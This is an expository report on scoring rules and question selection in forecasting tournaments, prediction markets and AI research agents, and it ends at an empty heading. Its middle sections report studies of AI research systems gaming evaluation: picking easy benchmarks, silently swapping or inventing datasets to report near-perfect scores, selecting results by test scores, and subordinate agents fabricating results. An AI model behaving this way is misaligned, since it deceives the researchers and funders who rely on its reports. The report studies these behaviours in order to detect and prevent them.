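# Separating Who Chooses the Question from Who Is Scored on the Answer

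## Choosing, answering and resolving: the three jobs in a scored prediction

A scored prediction is a forecast, usually a probability, that someone later gives a numerical score based on what happened. Weather services score their rain forecasts this way, and forecasting tournaments rank entrants by their scores. Prediction markets do something similar with money. Developers of AI systems also score predictions, both to train models and to judge AI agents that plan and run experiments.

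Someone has to choose the question for each forecast. Forecasters who choose their own can build a good record by predicting things that are already nearly certain. Similarly, an AI agent rewarded for predicting experimental results can choose experiments whose results it already mostly knows, a habit called easy-experiment selection. One group of remedies gives the choice of question to an organizer, an exchange, a random draw, an adversary, or a second AI model with its own reward.

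### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The most familiar one goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that left nothing to gain from this. In the one-term form that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is

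$$(p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% for rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens.

Brier's own version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", which doubles the number and gives a range from 0 to 2. Both versions are still in use, so two published Brier scores can differ by a factor of two for no reason except bookkeeping. In his worked example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. A person unable to tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% each time, for a score of 0.42. (In the one-term form these are 0.095 and 0.21.)

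Brier was after what is now called a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ gets the best expected score by reporting $q$, and strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat payment of $5 for any forecast is proper, since no report earns the expert more than an honest one, but it gives the expert no reason to be accurate. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, note that a fixed payment for each correct yes-or-no call elicits only the likelier outcome, not its probability, so a forecaster who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure give the same answer.

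The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. Suppose the event has probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. With probability $q$ the score is $(1-p)^2$, and otherwise it is $p^2$, so the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is the expected penalty for misreporting. It is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, which is all that strict properness requires. The second term is the expected score of a forecaster who reports honestly and is calibrated, meaning that events she puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. It does not contain $p$, so changing the report cannot reduce it. It depends only on how uncertain the question is, and equals 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.24 at 60%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%.

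Properness therefore encourages the forecaster to answer a given question honestly, but it doesn't constrain which question she picks. If she can pick, she can shrink the second term, $q(1-q)$, at will. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, derive the same term and use it to prove that a forecaster can do better by skipping a question even when she knows its probability exactly.

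Brier's colleagues presumably had no such opportunity. The trial forecasts covered rain over six-hour periods, and the forecasters had no control over the weather. Brier observed that the score could improve only if more of the forecasts were near 0 or 1. A forecaster on a fixed schedule has to get better at forecasting rain to achieve this, but one who may choose the days could instead forecast only in the dry season.

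Changing the scoring formula does not remove the difficulty. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that under every strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is a strictly concave function of the probability. A designer can tilt this curve but cannot flatten it, so the expected penalty on a question at 50% is always higher than the average of the penalties for a certain yes and a certain no.

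### Who holds which job

Any scored prediction involves three roles, which this report calls the chooser, the answerer and the resolver. The chooser decides which question to ask or which experiment to run. The answerer makes the prediction and receives the score. The resolver determines the correct answer, and may be a judge, a data source or the experiment itself.

| Setting | Chooser | Answerer | Resolver |
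|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | The organizer, often drawing on suggestions | The entrants | The organizer's staff, following published criteria |
| Prediction market | Usually the exchange, sometimes any user | The traders | A named data source, a vote, or the market's creator |
| Proposer-solver training | A model that writes problems | A model that tries to solve them | An automatic check, such as running a program |
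| AI research agent working alone | The agent | The agent | The experiment, which the agent runs and reads |

Forecasting platforms often separate the roles deliberately. On Metaculus, a large public platform, any user can submit a question, but community-elected volunteer moderators must approve it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* allow only the company's administrators to resolve questions, and a question must not give its author that authority. The guidelines also exclude most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so the resolver's workload limits what the chooser can ask.

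An organizer who publishes a list of questions chooses the question pool, the declared set from which questions are selected. If entrants may then skip questions, they do part of the choosing too, so the separation is incomplete. The organizer does all of the choosing only if entrants must answer every question or the scoring penalizes skipping.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so the price can serve as a probability. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, takes ideas for markets from members and staff. According to Kalshi's *What is the market life cycle*, an idea goes through approval by the company's markets team and a regulatory review before trading opens, and a source fixed in advance settles the result. The member who proposes a market has some say in how it resolves, because Kalshi's *Suggesting a New Market*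 asks for a settlement source and a closing date along with the title.

Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, likewise decides which markets to list. Users can suggest markets but not create them, according to Polymarket's *Can I create my own market?* That may be changing. *The Right to Ask a Question*, a newsletter post, quotes a Polymarket intern announcing that user-created markets come next. Resolution is already open to outsiders. Under the rules Polymarket publishes for most of its markets, anyone can propose the outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone can dispute it within two hours by posting the same amount. After a second dispute, the question goes to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA. The procedure doesn't bar people who have bet on a market from proposing its outcome.

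Manifold, where people bet play money, lets one person do all three jobs. Whoever creates a market also resolves it, using their own judgment, and may bet on it too. Moderators step in only in exceptional cases. The site suggests that people motivate themselves by betting "yes" on their own goals and letting friends bet "no". James Grugett of Manifold recalled that when the company was starting out, nearly everyone who heard that creators would resolve their own markets thought it was crazy. The benefit is that people can create markets on questions only they can resolve, such as whether they enjoyed something.

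Traders also choose their questions, since nobody has to trade in every market, but easy questions attract them much less than they attract an entrant judged on an average Brier score. This is because a trader's expected profit depends on the gap between the price and the true probability. In Manifold's example, a share that costs 50 cents on an event with a true probability of 60% earns the buyer 10 cents on average. A share in a near-certain event earns almost nothing when its price already reflects that near-certainty.

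Chen and colleagues describe a market in which each forecast receives its own score minus the score of the forecast before it. Suppose the market uses the Brier score, the previous forecast was $r$, and a trader who believes $q$ moves it to $q$. The expected scores of both forecasts include the same term for the question's difficulty, $q(1-q)$, which cancels in the subtraction. Her expected improvement is therefore $(r-q)^2$, which depends only on the error she corrects. This assumes she considers only the current trade. If she expects to trade again, she may profit by first misleading the other traders and then correcting them.

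The cancellation requires subtracting someone else's forecast, and an AI research agent working alone has none to subtract. The agent decides which experiment to run, predicts the result, runs the experiment and is rewarded if the prediction holds. The experiment is the resolver, but the agent often writes the measuring code and reports the reading, so the resolver is only as independent as that code and that report. Even if the measurement is honest, the same agent both chooses the question and answers it.

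Proposer-solver training, a machine learning method, divides choosing and answering between a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them, though one model sometimes does both. The proposer gets its own reward, which usually depends on how the solver does.

### One hundred experiments

An invented example puts numbers on the lone agent's position. The figures are an illustration and do not describe any real system.

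A research agent has 100 possible experiments, each with a yes-or-no result. Seventy-five are routine, and the agent is 95% sure of each result. Twenty are contested, and the agent is only 60% sure of each result, though each has a fixed answer that it does not know. The last five are pure noise, like coin flips whose results give no information about anything else, including the next flip. The agent is calibrated and can tell the three kinds apart.

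To compare what the experiments are worth, some measure of information is necessary. The standard one is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that seeing it removes:

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

In this example, useful information is the entropy of the outcome in bits, except that noise counts as zero. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The exception is needed because a coin flip has the highest entropy a yes-or-no question can have, but knowing how it landed is useless.

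| Kind | Number | Chance that the prediction holds | Expected Brier score | Useful information per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 75 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.286 bits |
| Contested | 20 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.971 bits |
| Noise | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 bits |

All 100 experiments together hold about 40.9 bits of useful information, and the 20 contested ones account for 19.4 of them.

Now suppose the agent earns one unit for each confirmed prediction and has time for 20 experiments. Twenty routine experiments would earn it 19 units on average, and the 20 contested ones would earn it 12. Replacing a routine experiment with a contested one lowers its expected earnings by 0.35 units, and replacing one with noise lowers them by 0.45, so the agent runs only routine experiments. The same is true for any budget up to 75 experiments, when the routine ones run out. The people paying for the research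 receive 5.7 bits from the 20 routine experiments, but the 20 contested ones could have given them 19.4.

A strictly proper scoring rule leads to the same selection as the cruder scheme of payment per confirmed prediction. An agent that wants a low average Brier score compares expected scores of 0.0475, 0.24 and 0.25 and chooses the question with 0.0475.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, shows the conflict more clearly. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and Waghmare and Ziegel show that an honest forecaster's expected penalty equals the entropy of the outcome. With logarithms to base 2, the agent's expected penalty is 0.286 for a routine experiment and 0.971 for a contested one, the same figures as in the last column of the table. Ignoring noise, the agent's expected penalty on an experiment equals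 the amount of information it expects to gain from it.

The measure of useful information treats all experiments as equally important, although a routine experiment with an unexpected result may be the most valuable of the year. Entropy partly accounts for this, since about three quarters of the 0.286 bits comes from the one-in-twenty chance of a surprise. But equally unlikely surprises count the same, whether they overturn a theory or reveal a loose cable.

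Setting noise to zero is also easier in theory than in a laboratory, where it can be hard to tell a coin flip from a difficult open question. The lone agent at least avoids noise, as it avoids contested experiments, to protect its own score. A chooser that simply sought the greatest uncertainty would run the five coin flips first.

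## Estimating how much self-chosen questions inflate a score

Taking the choice of question away from forecasters requires effort and sometimes expertise, so an organizer will first want to know how much free choice distorts the scores. The theory describes a forecaster who cares only about her average score and judges difficulty perfectly, but studies of actual forecasters and AI systems have found weaker and less consistent effects.

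### When skipping a question pays

Sempere and Lawsen work out which questions such a forecaster should skip. Suppose her average Brier score is $p(1-p)$, with $p$ no greater than one half. On a question with true probability $q$, her expected score is at best $q(1-q)$. This is worse than her average whenever $q$ lies between $p$ and $1-p$, so she should skip every such question.

If $p = 0.1$, her average is 0.09, and she should skip everything between 10% and 90%. If she has answered ten questions and adds one at 30%, which has an expected score of 0.21, her expected average rises to about 0.101. She would probably drop in the ranking even though nobody could have made a better forecast on that question.

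Their second theorem holds for every outcome, not just in expectation. If a forecaster's average is $b^2$, where $b$ is below one half, any forecast between $b$ and $1-b$ will worsen it. For an average of 0.09, $b$ is 0.3. A forecast of 40% then scores 0.16 at best, so it worsens her average even if she leaned the right way.

The skipping rule also gets stricter as a forecaster follows it, because skipping lowers her average and a lower average rules out more questions. Once her average is 0.0475, she should skip every question to which she assigns a probability between 5% and 95%. If she followed the rule to its limit, she would answer one question she is certain about and then stop.

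Some platforms try to correct for difficulty with a relative Brier score, which is the forecaster's score minus the crowd's score on the same question, so a negative number means she beat the crowd. This works much like the market that pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. But if the platform then averages the relative scores, a forecaster can again improve her average by skipping any question where she expects to beat the crowd by less than she usually does.

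Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question on which the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that the event won't happen. She says 0% and beats the crowd by 0.0025. (They print half that figure, but the one-term Brier score gives 0.0025.) They observe that good forecasters tend to have relative scores below -0.05, so a perfect answer to this question would worsen a good forecaster's average.

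Adding up the relative scores removes this problem. Suppose she has answered 20 questions with an average relative score of -0.05, for a total of -1. The 5% question improves her total to -1.0025 but worsens her average to about -0.048. A sum rewards her for answering any question on which she expects to beat the crowd, however slightly. This works only with relative scores, because every answer adds a penalty under plain Brier scores, and a forecaster would get the best total by answering nothing.

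Summing can also reward people who know nothing about a question for copying the crowd. Suppose the platform compares each forecaster with the average of the others' scores, where lower is better, and two others have said 20% and 60%. If the event happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and someone who copied their mean forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. The copier beats the average by 0.04 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying never does worse than leaving the question blank under this comparison. If the platform instead compares each forecaster with the crowd's combined forecast, copying that forecast earns zero.

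Even when scores are summed, a forecaster with limited time will choose the questions where she can beat the crowd by the most. Sempere and Lawsen don't think this is necessarily bad, since it may direct her attention to where it is useful.

### Free choice in forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world events, gave its participants the incentive that the first theorem describes. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants could choose which events to forecast and aimed to minimize their average Brier score over the events they chose. Between September 2011 and July 2014, over 4,300 people made about 458,000 forecasts on more than 300 events, but almost 66% of the possible pairs of person and event had no forecast.

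Bo and colleagues think it safe to assume that people favored subjects they knew and events that looked easy to predict, which would make them appear more expert than they were. One could compare people only on the questions they all answered, but there may be few or none. For example, a financial analyst who covers carmakers and one who covers telecoms companies may have no forecasts in common.

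Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a way around this. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together, so that people who answered different questions can be placed on one scale. In 2016, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted it to forecasts that people make at different times before an event:

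$$y_{ij} = b_{0j} + (b_{1j} - b_{0j})\,e^{-b_2 t_{ij}} + \lambda_j\theta_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s forecast on question $j$, stretched from the 0-to-1 scale onto the full number line, and $t_{ij}$ is the number of days left until the question resolves. The question's easiness moves from $b_{0j}$ far in advance to $b_{1j}$ when it resolves, at a speed set by $b_2$. $\theta_i$ is the person's skill, $\lambda_j$ is how much skill matters on this question, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining error.

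The data for that model came from 241 of the project's most active forecasters and 157 yes-or-no events. Each forecaster had answered at least 127 of the events, and only 8% of the forecaster-event pairs had no forecast. Having so few missing forecasts makes the estimation easier, but selecting active forecasters leaves out the people who skipped the most events.

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, then added people's choices of questions to the model, so that it estimated a person's skill from which questions she answered as well as from her forecasts. They compared this model with a simpler one and found that the choices added information beyond the forecasts, because good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones.

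That is nearly the opposite of what the theorem implies people should do. Perhaps diligent people both answer more questions and forecast better. The finding is about how many questions people chose, so it doesn't show how easy those questions were or how much choosing them improved anyone's Brier score.

Bo and colleagues built a different item response model around the Brier score. It gives more weight to questions that better distinguish skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. Its skill estimates from the first three years predicted fourth-year Brier scores better than the raw averages did. The estimates were also highly correlated with the raw averages, which suggests that the correction made mostly small changes to the ranking.

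These models can give wrong estimates if people choose questions for reasons the model doesn't account for. In their initial analysis, Bo and colleagues treated the missing forecasts as missing at random. But if people answer a question only when they know the answer, its forecasts will mostly be good, and the model may underestimate how hard the question was.

Tournament organizers also use a simpler correction, described in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). They subtract the average score on a question from each forecaster's score and divide by the standard deviation, so an average performance counts as zero whether the question is easy or hard. If they then average these standardized scores, a strong forecaster still has a reason to skip questions on which she expects to be only slightly better than the others.

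All of this assumes that people can tell which questions they will do well on. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, found no sign that novices can. In one of their experiments, 270 people recruited online each forecast three questions on economics, politics or conflict. Some chose their three from a menu of 5, 10, 15 or 25, and others had no choice. The top 10% would share a $500 bonus. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, although people with no choice rated their prior knowledge lower (1.55, against 2.12 for the largest menu).

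In a second experiment with 307 people, everyone received their three favorite questions, but half believed the questions were assigned at random. This belief made no detectable difference to accuracy either, so merely feeling in control doesn't seem to help much.

Both experiments were too small to rule out weak effects, and each person attended only one session of about an hour. Someone who spends months on a tournament has more opportunity to learn which questions are easy. Still, the menu experiment gives reason to doubt that free choice automatically produces a large distortion, because the novices chose topics they felt they knew more about and gained nothing measurable.

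Letting people choose their questions can also improve accuracy. Widmer and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bennett and colleagues in which crowds whose members chose their own general knowledge questions gave more accurate combined answers than crowds with assigned questions. A good score on self-chosen questions may therefore reflect real expertise in the subjects people chose, and an organizer who assigns questions at random will lose some of the benefit of that expertise.

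### A test on AI research systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether AI systems that carry out research choose easy benchmarks (datasets used to measure how well a method works). It studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a machine learning project from an idea to a finished paper.

A system might choose popular benchmarks if it were offered familiar ones, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each item is a string of colored shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The researchers made 20 datasets, each harder than the one before in exactly one respect: a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol, or longer strings. They named the datasets with random five-letter codes, shuffled their order for every run,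 and asked the system to choose four.

The AI Scientist v2 produced 1,000 research ideas with a prompt that gave a best earlier score for each dataset, and another 1,000 with a prompt that gave no scores. The researchers had set the scores lower for harder datasets. Only 350 ideas in the first group and 308 in the second named their benchmarks explicitly, and the percentages below come from these.

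| Difficulty tier | Share of picks, earlier scores shown | Share of picks, no scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

A system that ignored difficulty would take about a fifth of its picks from each tier. The AI Scientist v2 did roughly that when it saw no scores, which is expected because it had only random codes to choose from. When it could see which datasets had high scores, it took almost half its picks from the easiest tier.

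The reason the system ended up with an easier set of tests is less clear. The easiest datasets also had the highest scores to beat, so a system trying to report an improvement had some reason to avoid them. It may have taken a high earlier score as a sign of a good or well-established benchmark.

Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard datasets. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it chose benchmarks, it picked the first four on the list. Without the earlier scores, the figure was 79.6%. Because the order was random, this didn't make the tests easier on average, but anyone who controlled the order could have largely controlled the choice.

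Neither system received a reward for confirmed predictions, so the test shows a tendency that one of them already had. It doesn't show how either would respond to such a reward. A system trained with that reward might favor easy experiments much more strongly.

A system can also make a question easier in a less visible way, by changing the data. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that no method could be expected to score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, rather than using the test answers, and its papers sometimes didn't mention the change.

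Selection can also happen after the results are in. Both systems use an internal reward to decide which of several finished experiments to build on or report. Luo and colleagues tested this reward on five candidates, then reversed the test results so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and vice versa. After the reversal, the AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. Choosing an experiment by its test results makes the final score higher than the method would get on new data, even if someone else chose the original question.

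Much stronger agents have appeared since, and the 2026 studies of them focus more on how the agents run and report experiments than on which experiments they choose. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) covers three frontier agents in 13 areas of computer science and identifies experimental rigor as their main weakness. The agents routinely failed to plan, carry out and faithfully report experiments. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes two case studies that point to selective reporting more than to invented results.

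*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is more reassuring on one point. Seven of 11 people surveyed expected the agent to cherry-pick results or "p-hack" (try analyses until one gives a favorable answer). The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code, and found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five before the final draft.

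Standard evaluations are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that most benchmarks for such agents reward completing a task or answering accurately in a single turn, and only a minority test whether the research is sound or reproducible. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the McNamara fallacy, valuing only what is easy to measure, already influences which problems these systems take on.

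*MECHVAR* (Guo, 2026) measured how much less an experiment can reveal when it is chosen for its score. The test used programs that recognize handwritten digits, with two artificial clues planted in the data. Seven possible experiments, such as removing one of the clues, could help distinguish six explanations of how a program reached its answers. After a single experiment, a rule that always chose the one with the highest expected accuracy had identified the right explanation 62% of the time. A rule that chose the experiment on which the explanations disagreed most was right 89% of the time.

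Averaged over budgets of zero to four experiments, the accuracy-seeking rule scored 0.78 for identifying the explanation, compared with about 0.87 for random choice and 0.90 for the disagreement rule, which had the same information. Because these rules were fixed formulas rather than AI agents, the results show how much accuracy-seeking lowers the score but not how common it is.

### The gap in the hundred experiments

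The invented agent with 100 experiments makes it possible to calculate the inflation exactly. Left to itself, the agent runs only routine experiments. The alternative here is a uniform draw, in which every experiment has the same chance of selection. Of 20 experiments drawn this way, 15 will be routine, four contested and one noise, on average. The expected Brier score is

$$0.75 \times 0.0475 + 0.20 \times 0.24 + 0.05 \times 0.25 \approx 0.096.$$

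| | Self-chosen | Uniform draw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mean Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.096 |
| Useful information per experiment | 0.286 bits | 0.409 bits |
| Useful information from 20 experiments | 5.7 bits | 8.2 bits |

The agent has the same knowledge in both columns, but when it chooses its own experiments, its Brier score halves and the people funding the research learn about 30% less. Even the uniform draw yields well under half of the 19.4 bits in the 20 contested experiments.

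A gap of this size can reverse a ranking. A weaker agent that is only 92% sure of each routine result and has no idea about the contested ones would have an expected score of 0.074 if it chose its own experiments. That is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.096 the stronger agent can expect from a uniform draw.

However, the scores themselves are a poor way to detect the problem. At 95% confidence, a correct prediction scores 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.9025, so one more wrong prediction among 20 experiments raises the average by 0.045, which is nearly the whole gap. An evaluator would need roughly 130 results from each method of selection to detect the gap reliably, at about two standard errors.

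The evaluator can learn much more from the choices. If the evaluator knows which experiments are routine, 20 routine picks out of 20 are already suspicious, because a uniform random draw from this pool would produce them only about once in 670 attempts.

### Checks an evaluator can run

The most useful check is therefore to compare the difficulty of the chosen questions with that of the unchosen ones, which requires a record of the available questions. A tournament publishes its list, but a research agent may never write down the experiments it decided against. Bisht and colleagues recommend registering all AI-generated hypotheses in advance in a central repository, which would provide part of this record.

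The evaluator also needs a measure of difficulty that the answerer doesn't control. In a tournament, the crowd's Brier score on each question will serve. Write $C_{\text{all}}$ for the crowd's average score over the whole list, $C_{\text{chosen}}$ for its average on the questions one forecaster chose, and $S$ for her own average on those questions. Her apparent advantage then splits in two:

$$C_{\text{all}} - S = (C_{\text{all}} - C_{\text{chosen}}) + (C_{\text{chosen}} - S).$$

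The first bracket is what she gained by choosing questions that the crowd also found easy, and the second is how much better she did than the crowd on the same questions. Suppose the crowd averages 0.16 on the whole list and 0.10 on her questions, and she averages 0.09. She appears to be ahead by 0.07, but 0.06 of that comes from her choice of questions. If the first bracket is small compared with the differences between entrants, choosing their own questions probably has little effect on the ranking, and separation may not be worth the effort.

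When a specialist picks hard questions in her own field, the first bracket is near zero or negative, so the calculation doesn't count her expertise as choosing easy questions. The calculation requires enough other people to have answered the same questions, and their choices about which questions to answer can bias it. If everyone skips the hard questions except the few who know the answers, those questions will look easy.

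With an AI agent there may be no crowd. The evaluator can instead have other models predict all the results, or run a random sample of the experiments the agent did not choose and see how well the agent predicts those.

For AI research, the evaluator should read the logs and code as well as the paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of flaw, including poorly chosen benchmarks, in a balanced set of 200 cases for each kind. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it read only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also read the logs and code. For benchmark choice, its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.5%.

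Even with the logs, the automatic reader wrongly flagged 42% of the projects whose benchmarks were fine, while catching 87% of those with badly chosen benchmarks. If 100 of 1,000 projects had badly chosen benchmarks, it would flag 87 of those and 378 of the others, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. Such a reader can select projects for a person to examine, but its flags are too unreliable to disqualify anyone.

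## Assigning the questions to organizers

An organizer who writes one list of questions for every entrant takes most of the choice away from the forecasters. The main example is Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a program that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched in 2011. IARPA recruited several research groups to compete, including the Good Judgment Project. Each group built its own platform and ran its own tournament, but all of them forecast the same questions.

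ACE gave every group the same list of questions, so no group could look better than its rivals by choosing easier ones. People within a group could still choose which questions on the list to answer, and participants in the Good Judgment Project left almost two-thirds of the possible forecasts blank.

A group could also gain an edge by recruiting better forecasters. In a follow-up program, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA removed this advantage by assigning volunteers to the groups at random. The competition's first season, in 2018, had 188 questions, and the active forecasters in one group answered an average of about 14.

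### Preparing the list

The organizer first declares the subjects and size of the question pool and the period in which the questions must resolve. ACE's questions covered several subjects and ran for a few weeks to several months. The pool has to be large because luck affects scores too much when there are few questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organizers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project found its "superforecasters" this way. Declaring the pool in advance prevents an organizer from quietly dropping the questions on which a favored entrant did badly.

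The questions themselves need answers that are both clear and meaningful. The online guide *Best practices for question writing* gives an example, adapted from a real Good Judgment Project question, that asks whether an incident in the South China Sea would cause loss of life. The question would have resolved as yes if a warship had accidentally run over a fishing boat, even though it was interesting because of the political conflict over the sea.

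Other questions fail because the answer depends on something irrelevant. One question about AI progress asked when a system would play Angry Birds at a superhuman level without hard-coded knowledge. Few people were working on the game, so the answer mostly depended on whether someone with money and skill took an interest. An organizer can also make a question trivial by choosing a bad threshold. The guide's example is whether global investment in AI research will be below $100 trillion in 2020. A threshold between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have been worth forecasting.

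A precisely worded question can also miss the event it is meant to cover. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the rules of a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, describes this as a tension between specificity and relevance. If the organizer defines a complicated event by one or two exact scenarios, the event may happen in some other way. GJ Open therefore offers a mix of narrow and looser questions and invites forecasters to choose the ones they are comfortable with, which gives some of the choice back to them.

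The organizer then chooses the source that will be used to resolve the question. GJ Open either names a data source or relies on credible media reports. When an agency publishes a figure and later revises it, the first figure counts. When an event happens, GJ Open closes the question retroactively and counts only forecasts made up to the day before, so nobody can score well by forecasting after the event but before staff close the question. GJ Open also makes the final decision on how a question resolves, can void it, and generally won't explain in advance how it would resolve a hypothetical case. Forecasters therefore have to trust the organizer both to choose the questions and to resolve them.

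Finally, the organizer releases the same questions to everyone at the same time, so nobody gets a head start unless the list leaks. A forecaster can still choose when to answer, and most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. GJ Open handles this by scoring each day separately. It compares the forecaster with the crowd on the days when she had a forecast, then multiplies the result by the share of days she covered. If she joins for the last tenth of the period and beats the crowd by 0.05, she gets credit for only 0.005. She still gains by waiting if she expects to do worse than the crowd in the early days.

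### The price of a skipped question

The organizer must also decide what happens when a forecaster leaves a question blank. Every rule in common use leaves her something to gain.

| Rule | What a forecaster can still gain |
|---|---|
| Average the Brier scores of the questions she answered | A better average from answering only near-certain questions |
| Require an answer to every question | Time saved by answering carelessly or copying the crowd |
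| Fill in 50% | The most credit for her time from near-certain questions |
| Fill in the crowd's forecast, or add up scores relative to the crowd and count a skip as zero | The crowd's accuracy on every question she ignores |
| Adjust scores for difficulty, then average them | A better average from skipping questions where her advantage is small |

Requiring everyone to answer every question removes the choice completely, but a large tournament has more questions than one person can research. Widmer and colleagues warn that tired forecasters are likely to produce less independent forecasts, which makes the crowd's combined forecast worse. They suggest assigning each person a few questions instead. People may lose interest, however, if they can't choose their questions.

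Widmer and colleagues' two experiments on novices found no effect of choice on accuracy, and they also tested this worry. People who believed their questions came from a random draw reported about as much motivation, enjoyment and confidence as people who believed they had chosen. In the experiment with menus of different sizes, reported motivation did not differ detectably either. People with no choice seemed to enjoy the task less than those who chose from a menu of 15, but the overall test for differences was not significant (p = 0.17).

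These results suggest that assigning questions is safe for short, paid tasks. But the participants earned $8 for one session and had to forecast three questions to complete it. Volunteers in a months-long tournament can leave if the questions bore them.

Filling in a default forecast avoids compulsion. Suppose the organizer enters 50% for every blank, which costs 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ can expect a score of $q(1-q)$ if she answers honestly, so answering improves her expected score by

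$$0.25 - q(1-q) = (q - 0.5)^2.$$

The expected gain from answering is never negative, so she has no reason to skip a question if answering takes no effort. But if her time is limited, she gains most by answering the easiest questions. Answering improves her expected score by 0.2025 when her probability is 95%, and by only 0.01 when it is 60%. If the invented research agent had time for only 20 of its 100 experiments and got a default of 50% on the rest, it would still run 20 routine ones.

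A better default is the crowd's forecast, $r$, which makes an answer worth $(q-r)^2$. A forecaster then gains nothing by answering a question on which everyone already gives the correct forecast of 95%. Good Judgment Inc., which runs GJ Open, has reportedly scored its superforecasters this way, using their median forecast for any question that one of them skips.

This gives the same ranking as adding up relative scores and counting a skipped question as zero, the rule that GJ Open uses in its public competitions. Write $S$ for a forecaster's score on a question and $C$ for the crowd's. With the crowd's forecast filled in, her total is

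$$\sum_{\text{answered}} S + \sum_{\text{skipped}} C = \sum_{\text{all}} C + \sum_{\text{answered}} (S - C).$$

The first sum on the right is the same for everyone, so only the relative scores affect the ranking. Under either rule, a specialist who answers 10 questions well can finish ahead of a generalist who answers 100 with a smaller total advantage. An organizer looking for specialists may want this, but it is a problem if the aim is to measure general forecasting skill, because the specialist gets credit for the crowd's accuracy on the other 90 questions.

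GJ Open doesn't allow anyone to withdraw a forecast, because people would withdraw when they expected a bad score. But it may still reward copying. Its graph for each question shows the average of the most recent 40% of forecasts, while its scoring compares people with the median of all current forecasts, including old ones. The graph is therefore more up to date than the median, and somebody who copied it every day might beat the median without knowing anything about the subject.

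Adjusting for difficulty can discourage honest forecasts, because standardizing the scores means dividing by their standard deviation, which depends on the outcome. Suppose the forecasts on a question average 10%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The Brier scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.005 if the event doesn't happen and about 0.045 if it does. A forecaster who believes 10% and reports it can expect to finish close to average. If she reports 1% instead, she has a 90% chance of beating the average by about 2.1 standard deviations and a 10% chance of falling below it by about 3.8. She therefore expects to finish about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, so the adjustment rewards her for exaggerating.

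### Prizes for the top few

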